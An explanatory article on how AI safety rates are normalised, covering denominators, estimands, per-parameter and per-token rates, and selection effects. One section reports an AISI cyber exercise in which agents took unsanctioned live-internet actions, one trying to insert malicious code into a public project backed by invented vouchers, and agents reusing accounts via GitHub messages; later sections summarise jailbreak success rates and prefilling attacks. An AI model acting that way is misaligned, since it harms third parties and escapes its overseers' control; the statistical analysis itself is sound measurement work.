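# Normalised safety rates for AI models: denominators, selection effects and surrogate measures

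## What a safety rate is made of

A safety rate is a count of harmful or unwanted outputs or events divided by some measure of the opportunity for them to occur, called the denominator. Examples are the share of a chatbot's responses that break a content policy, the share of attempted attacks on a model that succeed, and the number of crashes per million miles driven by autonomous cars. Dividing by the denominator is a form of normalisation, which means adjusting a count so that systems of different size or use can be compared. A chatbot with a hundred million users will probably produce more bad answers than one with a thousand users, even if it is much safer. AI developers and outside testers divide by responses, by tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), by attempts or by users. In principle they could also divide by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside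 a model.

### The parts of a rate

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, collects five responses to each, and finds that 150 of the 5,000 responses are harmful. The harmful share is 3%. That figure depends on five choices, and changing any one of them would have changed it.

The tester had to define the event, here a "harmful response". A definition can be exact and still useless. For example, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The tester also chose a denominator (responses, rather than prompts or users) and a population from which to draw the prompts. The population includes the conditions of the test, such as the hidden instructions given to the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it. Finally, a judge had to decide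 which responses met the definition. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for key phrases, or another model, and its verdicts can differ from the definition.

The last choice is the rule that combines several outputs into one verdict. Suppose the 150 harmful responses came from 20 prompts that drew four each and another 70 that drew one each. If a prompt fails when any of its five responses is harmful, 90 prompts fail and the rate is 9%. If it fails only when most of its responses are harmful, the same set of responses gives 20 failures and a rate of 2%.

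### Estimate and estimand

The 3% describes only the 5,000 responses the tester collected. Usually the tester wants to know something broader, such as what share of the chatbot's responses to the public next month will be harmful. Statisticians call the quantity the tester wants to know the estimand, and the figure computed from the sample the estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The new treatment had the higher survival rate in the trial, but calling it better is a claim about future patients, who were not in the trial. It also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, leaving aside side effects and cost. The same holds if one jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) succeeds in 65%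 of attempts and another in 40%.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires the two estimands to be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition, and they find that published comparisons of attack success rates (the share of adversarial attempts or goals judged to have succeeded) commonly fail it in a similar way. The second, "measurement validity", requires each estimate to be a sound measurement of its own estimand. A larger sample reduces chance error but does not help meet either condition.

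The right estimand depends on what the rate is for. Comparing two models requires the same prompts, settings and judge for both. The prompts can differ from those of ordinary users as long as the claim is only about prompts of that kind. Tracking one model line over time also requires the test to stay fixed between versions. Forecasting harm in use requires a sample that resembles use, or a correction for the difference. Deciding whether to release a model requires such a forecast, along with some idea of how severe each failure is and how many uses there will be.

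The most common figures in AI safety testing are poorly suited to forecasting. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard test sets with fixed scoring. They found that 166 (79%) used a pass-fail proportion as the main or only measure. Benchmark papers often present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues prefer a plainer term such as "observed frequency", and they propose correcting the figures by multiplying the share of prompts the model does not refuse in each category by that category's share of real traffic.

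Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of benchmark prompts on self-harm and 95.1% on hate and toxicity, so it failed to refuse 2.2% and 4.9%, a little over a twofold difference. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and hate for 0.14%. Multiplying each failure rate by the category's share of queries gives about 1.1 and 6.9 per 100,000 queries, roughly a sixfold difference. For sexual content and violence, the same formula gives about 0.90% and 0.15%, but the paper prints 0.12% and 1.15%, so those two rows need correcting. The method assumes that benchmark prompts within a category are about as hard to refuse as the ones users write, and that every failure to refuse is harmful. Both assumptions are doubtful, but weighting by real usage seems to adjust the rates in the right direction for forecasting.

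### One log of 122 runs

A real case shows how many rates a single log can yield. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the capabilities of advanced models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, using seven models on two cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent (a model working by itself through many steps) has to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

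On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped the exercise and reviewed all the runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. They found 19 distinct actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

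Three rates follow directly from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs affected | 10 / 122 | 8.2% | How often did a run contain any unsanctioned action? |
| Actions per run | 19 / 122 | 0.16 | How many such actions were there, on average, for each run started? |
| Actions per affected run | 19 / 10 | 1.9 | Once a run contained one such action, how many did it contain on average? |

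The middle figure, 0.16 actions per run, is the product of the other two and is easy to misread as 16% of runs. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) treated actions as runs when it reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action in 19 of the 122 tests. That would be 15.6% of runs, nearly double the true share.

The 8.2% is an average over very different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. If each of the seven models had equal weight, the average would be 3.4%. The headline rate therefore depends heavily on how often AISI chose to run Mythos 5, and it isn't useful to a reader who wants to know about a particular model.

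The 122 runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14% for the share of runs affected, but the effective sample is smaller than 122, so the correct interval is wider. The count of 19 also depends on how the reviewers separated one action from the next.

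The test conditions matter at least as much as the arithmetic. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and behaviour. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope, and the agents had no instructions to avoid social engineering. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the technical paper, thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. AISI had not anticipated their extent or severity, but noted that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Either way, the 8.2% is an estimate for this mix of models under permissive conditions, and AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

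Change from this baseline will also be hard to track. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests before resuming most of its work around the start of October. A lower rate in later runs could come from better-behaved models or from the new controls.

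The week before, Anthropic had reported finding three incidents in a review of 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs, or about one per 47,000 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is nearly four thousand times as high, but that ratio does not measure anything useful, because the event, the population and the conditions all differ. Anthropic counted incidents in which a model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions whether or not they succeeded. Anthropic's runs covered a broad set of evaluations, and AISI's came from a single exercise. AISI's agents also had internet access from the start, whereas in the Anthropic incidents the internet was reachable only by mistake.

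### Why counts need a denominator

The public record of AI harm consists largely of plain counts, which are even harder to interpret than rates. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled mostly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The same article reports that a separate monitor run by the OECD recorded 435 incidents in a month at the start of 2026. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. None of these figures shows whether AI systems are becoming more or less safe.

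Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists what a doubling of reported harms could mean: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Each would call for a different policy, and without a denominator nobody can tell them apart. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, group the causes into three factors, which one can write as a product:

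reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure here means the opportunity for harm. The rise from 233 to 362 is a factor of 1.55. If exposure tripled over the year and reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use fell by almost half. If exposure grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by about 29%. The database is equally consistent with both possibilities. This is the strongest argument for normalising, because use of AI has grown so fast that a raw count may rise even while every system in it improves.

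Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form of question that makes analysts state their denominator: among a given group that meets a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? They apply it to conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, counting those in which a chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. From usage figures and data published by OpenAI, they estimate 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 2.4 million and 4 million. Total harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 0.60 to 0.33. They class the trend as "mitigating", with modest confidence. Allowing for error in the estimates, their model gives that class a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating".

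Dividing by exposure removes only one of the three factors. The numerator still depends on the share of harms that are reported, which is low and uneven in the incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a few people could change the total by changing their habits. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, the databases also contain only what somebody has made public or volunteered. They lack the activity logs and system details that would help an outsider identify the causes of an incident. A stable bias does cancel out when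 one compares two periods, as Mengesha and colleagues reply, but press interest in AI has hardly been stable.

### Wrong denominators and selected samples

A normalised rate can mislead when its denominator does not measure the relevant exposure. Santoro describes three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If 2 injuries occurred in 1,000 encounters that involved 5,000 such decisions and 200,000 outputs, the rate would be 0.001% per output, 0.04% per decision or 0.2% per encounter. A vendor could truthfully advertise the per-output rate. But most of the outputs may have been generated in the background, where no clinician saw them, so their number would be a poor measure of the opportunities to hurt a patient.

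A rate can also mislead through a selection effect, when the cases in it differ systematically from the cases of interest. The self-harm estimate has this weakness because Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations and applied it to all conversations on the subject. For 2024 that share was 60%, and 60% of 4 million is the 2.4 million they report, so dividing harm by exposure just returns the 60%. The estimated fall to 0.33 likewise comes entirely from OpenAI's scores on difficult cases, averaged over the months of 2025 and weighted by user counts. Later models may well have improved on ordinary conversations too, but if those conversations are easier to handle than the ones OpenAI selected, the true rate was below 60% from the start, and fewer people received a bad answer than the estimate implies.

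## Rates per parameter, and when dividing by size is fair

Dividing a count by a measure of size gives a fair comparison when expected harm is proportional to that size, so that doubling the size doubles the harm if nothing else changes. The number of responses usually comes close to meeting this condition. If a company draws 10,000 responses at random from a week of chatbot traffic and then draws another 10,000, it should expect about twice as many harmful ones in the combined sample, so the harmful share stays roughly constant. However, a model with twice as many parameters does not give its users twice as many chances of a harmful response, so a rate per parameter can make a dangerous model look safe just because it is big.

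### The proportionality condition

Let N be the size of a system and Y the number of harmful events. A power law often describes the relationship between them reasonably well:

E[Y] = aN^b

Here E[Y] is the expected number of events, a represents how dangerous the system is at a given size, and b represents how fast harm grows with size. Dividing both sides by N gives:

E[Y] / N = aN^(b − 1)

If b is 1, size cancels out and the ratio equals a, the quantity the analyst wants. If b is below 1, the ratio falls as N grows, even though a is unchanged and nothing has become safer. With b = 0.5, for example, a system four times as large causes twice the harm but has half the rate. If b is above 1, the ratio makes large systems look worse than they are for their size.

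Road-safety researchers encountered this problem when measuring crashes per vehicle. Qin (2004), citing a 1995 paper by Hauer, writes that crash rates are useful only when the number of crashes is linearly related to exposure. Hauer's argument concerns the safety performance function, the curve linking the expected number of crashes on a road to its traffic. This curve is rarely a straight line, so the same road has different crash rates at different levels of traffic.

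Suppose a road has 10 crashes a year when 5,000 vehicles use it each day, and would have 20 a year with 20,000 vehicles. As traffic grows, the yearly rate falls from 2 crashes to 1 per thousand daily vehicles. If the city put up new warning signs in the meantime, officials might credit the signs with halving the risk, even though the rate would have halved without them. A fairer test would compare the number of crashes at the new traffic level with the 20 expected without the signs.

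The way analysts measure exposure can also create a false nonlinear relationship between exposure and accidents. Studies of pedestrians and cyclists often report "safety in numbers", where accidents less than double when traffic doubles. *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist in the same data?* (Elvik, 2013) concluded that this effect appears as a statistical artefact when researchers measure exposure as a rate, such as kilometres travelled per inhabitant per year. The paper recommends a plain count of road users instead.

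Even a well-measured curve may not show the effect of size alone. af Wåhlberg points out that inexperienced car drivers mostly drive short distances. Low-mileage drivers could then have more crashes per mile because they are inexperienced, and the curve would partly reflect experience. The same problem applies to AI models, since large models tend to come from richer developers.

### Patterns that come from the arithmetic

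A ratio is fair only if the relationship is linear and the line passes through zero. Medical researchers have often ignored the second condition when adjusting for body size. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, discusses the "per ratio" standard, which adjusts a biological measurement by dividing it by a physical one.

Suppose the average heart pumps 2 litres a minute plus 0.05 litres for every kilogram of body weight. A typical 50 kg person's heart then pumps 4.5 litres a minute, or 0.09 per kilogram, and a typical 100 kg person's pumps 7 litres, or 0.07 per kilogram. Both hearts are average for their owners' weight, but the ratio makes the heavier person's heart look 22% weaker. Dividing by parameters would distort a safety rate in the same way if some harm occurred regardless of model size.

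Kronmal says that Pearson, Neyman and Tanner had all warned about ratios, and that researchers had largely ignored the warnings. Pearson's warning, from 1897, concerns two ratios with the same denominator. If three quantities x, y and z are unrelated, x/z and y/z will still be correlated across a large number of cases, because a large z makes both ratios small and a small z makes both large. Pearson wrote that part of such a correlation "is solely due to his arithmetic", meaning the researcher's (quoted in Brett, 2004).

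For modest variation, the size of the false correlation is approximately:

r ≈ v_z² / √((v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²))

where v is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean. If all three vary by the same proportion, say 10%, the correlation is about 0.5. An analyst who divided both the harmful-response rate and the refusal rate of many models by their parameters would run into exactly this problem. The two results would tend to rise and fall together even if harmful answers and refusals were unrelated, and since AI models differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, the effect would be much stronger than in the 10% example.

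A ratio also tends to correlate with its own denominator. If Y and N are unrelated and their standard deviations are the same small fraction of their means, the correlation between Y/N and N is about −0.7. A plot of the ratio against size will then slope downward, and readers may mistake the slope for a finding about large systems.

### Defects per thousand lines of code

Software engineers often judge code by its defect density, the number of known defects divided by the length of the code, usually in thousands of lines. They argued for years about how defect density changes with component size. The conventional view was that smaller components contained relatively fewer faults, but Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, reported that medium-sized components were proportionately more reliable than small or large ones.

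The idea that defect content is lowest at some middle size became known as the Goldilocks Conjecture. According to *The optimal class size for object-oriented software* (2002), if the conjecture were true, designers should aim for that size when writing classes (the units that make up an object-oriented program), and breaking programs into smaller pieces would be harmful.

Earlier studies, summarised in *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000), disagreed on the best module size and on whether there was one. Shen and colleagues found that defect density declined with size in small modules but not in those above 500 lines, Withrow found a minimum near 200 lines, and Fenton and Ohlsson found no significant dependence on size.

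*Some Misconceptions About Lines of Code* (Rosenberg, 1997) and *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) argued that the pattern came from plotting defects divided by size against size. Suppose every module in a program has two known defects, whatever its length. Modules of 50, 200 and 1,000 lines then have 40, 10 and 2 defects per thousand lines. Plotted against length, these rates fall steeply, even though the number of defects is unrelated to length.

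Dividing defects by module size can also produce a curve with a minimum in the middle. Suppose a module of N lines has 1 + 0.002N + 0.00001N² defects on average. The expected number of defects rises with every added line, from 1.3 at 100 lines to 2.5 at 300 and 13 at 1,000. But the density is 13 per thousand lines at 100 lines, about 8.3 at 300 and 13 again at 1,000, so 300 lines looks like the ideal length.

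Whether 300 is a good length depends on why there is a constant of one defect per module. If each module brings its own connection errors, splitting a program adds defects, and the density is useful for deciding how to divide it. If testers look harder at short modules, splitting the program doesn't change the number of defects. The plot looks the same in both cases, so the software argument was hard to settle with densities alone.

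### Modelling the count

The better method is to leave the count undivided and estimate how it changes with size. Taking logarithms of the power law gives a straight line:

log E[Y] = log a + b log N

Poisson and negative binomial regression, standard methods for counts, can estimate a and b from data on many systems, including those with no harmful events. Dividing by N means assuming, without checking, that b is 1. If the estimate of b is close to 1, with a narrow confidence interval, the simple ratio is fine and easier to explain. Otherwise, the analyst can compare each system's count with the count the regression predicts for a system of its size.

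Earlier software research had mostly shown that larger modules tended to have more defects, without describing the shape of the relationship. *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship* analysed size and defects across the classes of four large products (Mozilla, Cn3d, JBoss and Eclipse) and consistently found that a class's size significantly affected how prone it was to defects.

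Regression can also separate size from the other things that vary with it. El Emam and colleagues applied this reasoning to measures of code design in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2001), which Wilson reviewed in 2011. A measure such as the number of connections between classes may seem to predict defects only because larger classes have both more connections and more defects. Previous validation studies had not allowed for this. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues write in *Does class size matter?* (2021) that defect prediction research has generally acknowledged the effect of size over the past 20 years.

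### Harm per billion parameters

A rate per parameter would be an ordinary safety rate divided by the size of the model. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model gives harmful answers in 4% of its responses on a test, and a 400-billion-parameter model does so in 8%. The rates are then 0.5% per billion parameters for the smaller model and 0.02% for the larger one, so the larger model looks 25 times safer even though it gives harmful answers twice as often. Fitting the power law to these two points gives an exponent of b = log 2 / log 50, or about 0.18, far below the 1 that dividing by size assumes.

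The problem becomes worse at larger sizes because a response rate cannot exceed 100%. A trillion-parameter model that gave a harmful answer every time would score 0.1% per billion parameters, the worst score possible at that size. An 8-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers only 1% of the time would score 0.125% and rank as less safe. To rank as safer, the smaller model would have to give harmful answers less than 0.8% of the time.

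Dividing harmful responses by parameter count is a mistake because parameters don't measure exposure. Users are exposed to responses, and each response is a new opportunity for harm, whatever the model's size. Response length is a more plausible denominator, since a longer response has more room for something harmful. Extra parameters may change what a model knows or how well it follows its safety training. The share of responses that are harmful might therefore differ between models, and dividing by size hides that difference.

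It is also unclear which parameters to count. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network is divided into many sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so far fewer parameters are active at any moment than the model has in total. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness of content from five models in the Qwen 3.5 family, two of which are mixtures of experts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and describes how severe and actionable the content is, not the share of responses that are harmful, but it can still show the effect of the denominator.

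| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Harm score | Score per billion total | Score per billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.017 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 0.66 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.113 | 0.113 |

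Dividing by total parameters sorts the models by size, with the largest ranked safest. Dividing by active parameters puts the 27-billion model first, although it has the highest harm score of the five. The 35-billion model drops from second place to last. The 9-billion model has the best undivided score.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the active parameter count is more closely related to the severity of harm than the total count, because the 27-billion model scored above both mixtures. The five scores offer little support for this. The rank correlation with the harm score is 0.6 for both counts, and fitting the power law gives b of about 0.14 for total parameters and 0.08 for active ones. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and a score capped at 1 cannot follow a power law indefinitely, but these scores show no sign of harm growing in proportion to either count.

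A developer could also easily game the rate by adding experts that the router almost never selects. Doubling the model's total parameters this way would leave its behaviour much the same but halve its harm per parameter.

No AI developer seems to publish a safety rate per parameter, though some model's documentation may contain one. Outsiders could not calculate it for many of the best-known models, because their developers keep the sizes secret. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) leaves several Gemini, Claude and GPT models out of its analysis of size for this reason. Researchers who study how harm relates to size generally plot one against the other or compare models of different sizes, which avoids the fallacy.

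### The case for adjusting

Taking size into account is still useful for comparing like with like. A company that needs a model small enough to run on a phone wants to know which small model is safest, and comparing them with the largest models doesn't help. A researcher who has invented a new kind of safety training wants to know whether a model improved because of the training or only because it was bigger.

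Capability is often a better basis for normalising than size, since two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they can do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Safetywashing*. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They wanted to identify "differential" progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what general improvement would have brought.

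The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, and took each model's position on that combination as its capability score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model. They repeated this last step using the estimated amount of training computation instead of the capability score.

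Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, the correlation was 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training computation. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlations were 62.1% and 61.5%. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that these alignment tests behave much like other capability tests, and they recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. They consider a correlation below 40% low, but note that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

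The models in that analysis, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The argument still holds, but only for some purposes. A high correlation shows that a safety score does not separate safety work from general progress, but the improvement may still be real. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes because they know more, the people who use them are safer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they say that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more damage if someone uses them maliciously.

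Dividing by capability would not achieve what they want. Their capability scores are centred on zero, with Mixtral 8x22B at 4.85, Falcon 40B at 0.54 and Llama-2 7B Chat at −1.86. If all three models were harmful in 5% of responses, dividing by capability would give about 1%, 9% and −2.7%. A negative rate of harm is meaningless, and the gap between the other two depends on where the scale's zero is set. Chatbot Arena ratings have the same problem because their zero point is arbitrary.

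Regression works even when a scale's zero is arbitrary. Safety rates are shares, so the usual choice is logistic regression, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. Suppose a regression on many models predicts that a typical 8-billion-parameter model gives harmful responses 3% of the time and a typical 400-billion-parameter model 10% of the time. The small model from the earlier example, at 4%, is a third worse than expected for its size, and the large one, at 8%, is a fifth better. The large model's developers may well have done better safety work. But a hospital choosing between the two would still get harmful responses twice as often from the large one, so it should compare the unadjusted rates.

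Matching, which compares only models of about the same size or capability, is simpler than regression and assumes less about the shape of the relationship. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked 70 models from the lowest share of harmful answers to the highest. The chat version of Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters came fifth. Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13B, a version of the same 13-billion-parameter model that another group had trained further, came 69th. Its makers say that their models follow instructions without refusing any request on moral grounds. Since the two models are the same size, the additional training is the likely cause of the difference.

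Both methods can remove too much. If large models are more dangerous because they know more chemistry, adjusting for knowledge of chemistry removes the effect that a regulator wants to find. An adjusted figure is suitable for judging the quality of the safety work, but reports should give the unadjusted figure beside it.

### Does harm grow with model size?

Any adjustment for size depends on how harm actually changes with size, and the results from 2025 and 2026 conflict.

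Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that larger models were somewhat safer. They wrote 509 prompts asking for help with harmful programming tasks, such as writing malware or getting around copyright protection, and gave them to models of 3 to 504 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on human labels to sort the responses into refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers with a warning and harmful answers without one. Model size had a correlation of −0.27 with harmful answers that had no warning and 0.21 with refusals.

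These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.27 means that size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in harmful answers between models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also give a rival explanation, which is that organisations rich enough to train very large models can afford to spend more on safety training. Five of the six models with the largest share of harmful answers had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and belonged to the Hermes and Nous lines of modified models, at least some of which were deliberately trained without refusals. So the correlation may also partly reflect a preference among hobbyists and small companies for modifying small models.

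*HarmProfile* suggests the opposite. Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 pieces of harmful content from 23 models without using jailbreaks. They placed each model in a workspace and asked it to evaluate a safety classifier, such as one that detects misinformation. Testing the classifier required harmful examples, which the models wrote. Half of the harm score came from an automated grader of severity, and the other half from comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini chose the more harmful of two pieces.

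They report that both the harmfulness and the diversity of the content grow with capability, but the evidence is much better for diversity (correlation 0.55, p = 0.018) than for harmfulness (correlation 0.35, p = 0.149). If harmfulness were unrelated to capability, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. They measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had classified as a test of alignment. The use of the same rating for both suggests that capability and alignment are hard to separate.

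These two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured how often a model was willing to help, and they labelled broken malware the same as working malware. Ma and colleagues measured how bad the content was once a model had produced it. A larger model could refuse more often and still write more dangerous material when it does comply. If it complied half as often as a smaller model but each answer was twice as useful to a criminal, the expected harm would be the same, and the two measures would show opposite trends.

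Medical tests measure a third kind of harm, dangerous error. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm. The models answered under six conditions, including with no additional material, with retrieved reference texts, and with a clinician's short explanation supporting the correct answer.

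On average, the models chose a high-risk wrong answer in 12.0% of cases when given no additional material and in 2.6% when given the clinician's explanation. Across all models and conditions, the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family (such as Qwen or Llama) for 8%. Wind and colleagues conclude that scaling alone has a much smaller effect than good evidence.

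However, the figures do not show that size matters little. The 8% does not measure the effect of size, because a family contains models of very different sizes. Differences between small and large models of the same family fall mostly within the 43% or so of the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. The 45% is also specific to the conditions chosen. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, and no hospital could supply that kind of help in practice. Wind and colleagues call the analysis of size descriptive, since their models also differ in training data, design and safety training.

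*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in the role of a general practitioner who can question and examine a simulated patient, order tests, and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. In one comparison of models of increasing size, diagnostic accuracy rose steadily from 40.4% to 54.1%. But Chen and colleagues found that adding parameters does not necessarily close the gap between the quality of a model's diagnoses and the safety of its decisions.

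Some of the models with the most accurate diagnoses too often treated patients they should have referred. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed it. Kimi K2.6, with an accuracy of 56.7%, missed only 40.3% of these referrals, but it also failed to manage 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated safely. Kimi would therefore look safer than Claude if a study counted only missed referrals, and less safe if it counted only unnecessary ones. Any apparent effect of model size on safety could likewise depend on which of these errors goes into the numerator.

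Training also changes the relationship. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, in which 324 people tried to provoke harmful responses from models of several sizes. Larger models were harder to provoke if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training, but not if they had other kinds of safety training. An exponent b estimated for one kind of harm and one training method is therefore a poor guide to how another model's safety rate should change with its size.

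## Rates per token, per claim and per step

Response length is a more plausible measure of exposure than model size, but dividing by length can also mislead. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer 1% of the time, but the first writes 500-token answers and the second writes 5,000-token answers. In 1,000 answers, each produces 10 harmful ones, but the first writes 500,000 tokens and the second 5 million. The first therefore has a rate of 20 harmful answers per million tokens, and the second has a rate of 2.

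Anyone who asks a question faces the same 1% risk from either chatbot. The second looks ten times safer per token because its answers are longer. A developer could exploit this by making a model add a long summary to every answer.

A rate per answer can be unfair in the other direction. If the longer answers contain ten pieces of advice and the shorter ones contain one, and each piece has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 9.6% of the longer answers will contain a harmful piece. The second chatbot would then look nearly ten times worse, although its advice is just as reliable. As with model size, the right denominator depends on whether harm grows in proportion to it.

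### Constant hazard

The hazard is the chance of a first failure at a given token, given none before it. A rate per token is meaningful when the hazard is about the same at every token. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through one token without a failure is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through L tokens is (1 − h) multiplied by itself L times. This gives:

P(failure in L tokens) = 1 − (1 − h)^L

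If h is one in 100,000, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1% chance of containing a failure, and a 100,000-token agent run has about a 63% chance. Multiplying h by L gives nearly the same result for the short answer but greatly overestimates the chance for the agent run, at 100%.

Under this assumption, the two chatbots have hazards of about 0.00002 and 0.000002, and the second is safer per token. The second would give harmful answers about 0.1% of the time if it wrote only 500 tokens, and the first would do so about 9.6% of the time if it wrote 5,000. But if harm depends entirely on whether a chatbot refuses or complies in its first sentence, both would still give harmful answers 1% of the time after a change in length. The original figures of 20 and 2 per million tokens fit both cases. A tester could find out which case applies by asking each chatbot for short and long answers to the same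 prompts, or by recording where in each answer the harm begins.

### Where in a response the hazard lies

The first few tokens of a model's answer to a harmful request seem to matter most for safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, with their base versions, which had no safety training. On a test of 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the chat version never did. When the researchers made the base version begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut the rate for Gemma's base version from 85.4% to 1.0%.

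They also gave the chat and base versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mainly taught the chat models to begin with a refusal. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

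The hazard in these models was therefore far from constant. One refusal by Llama-2 was 325 tokens long, and a rate per token would count all of them as exposure, even though the model had refused in the first few words.

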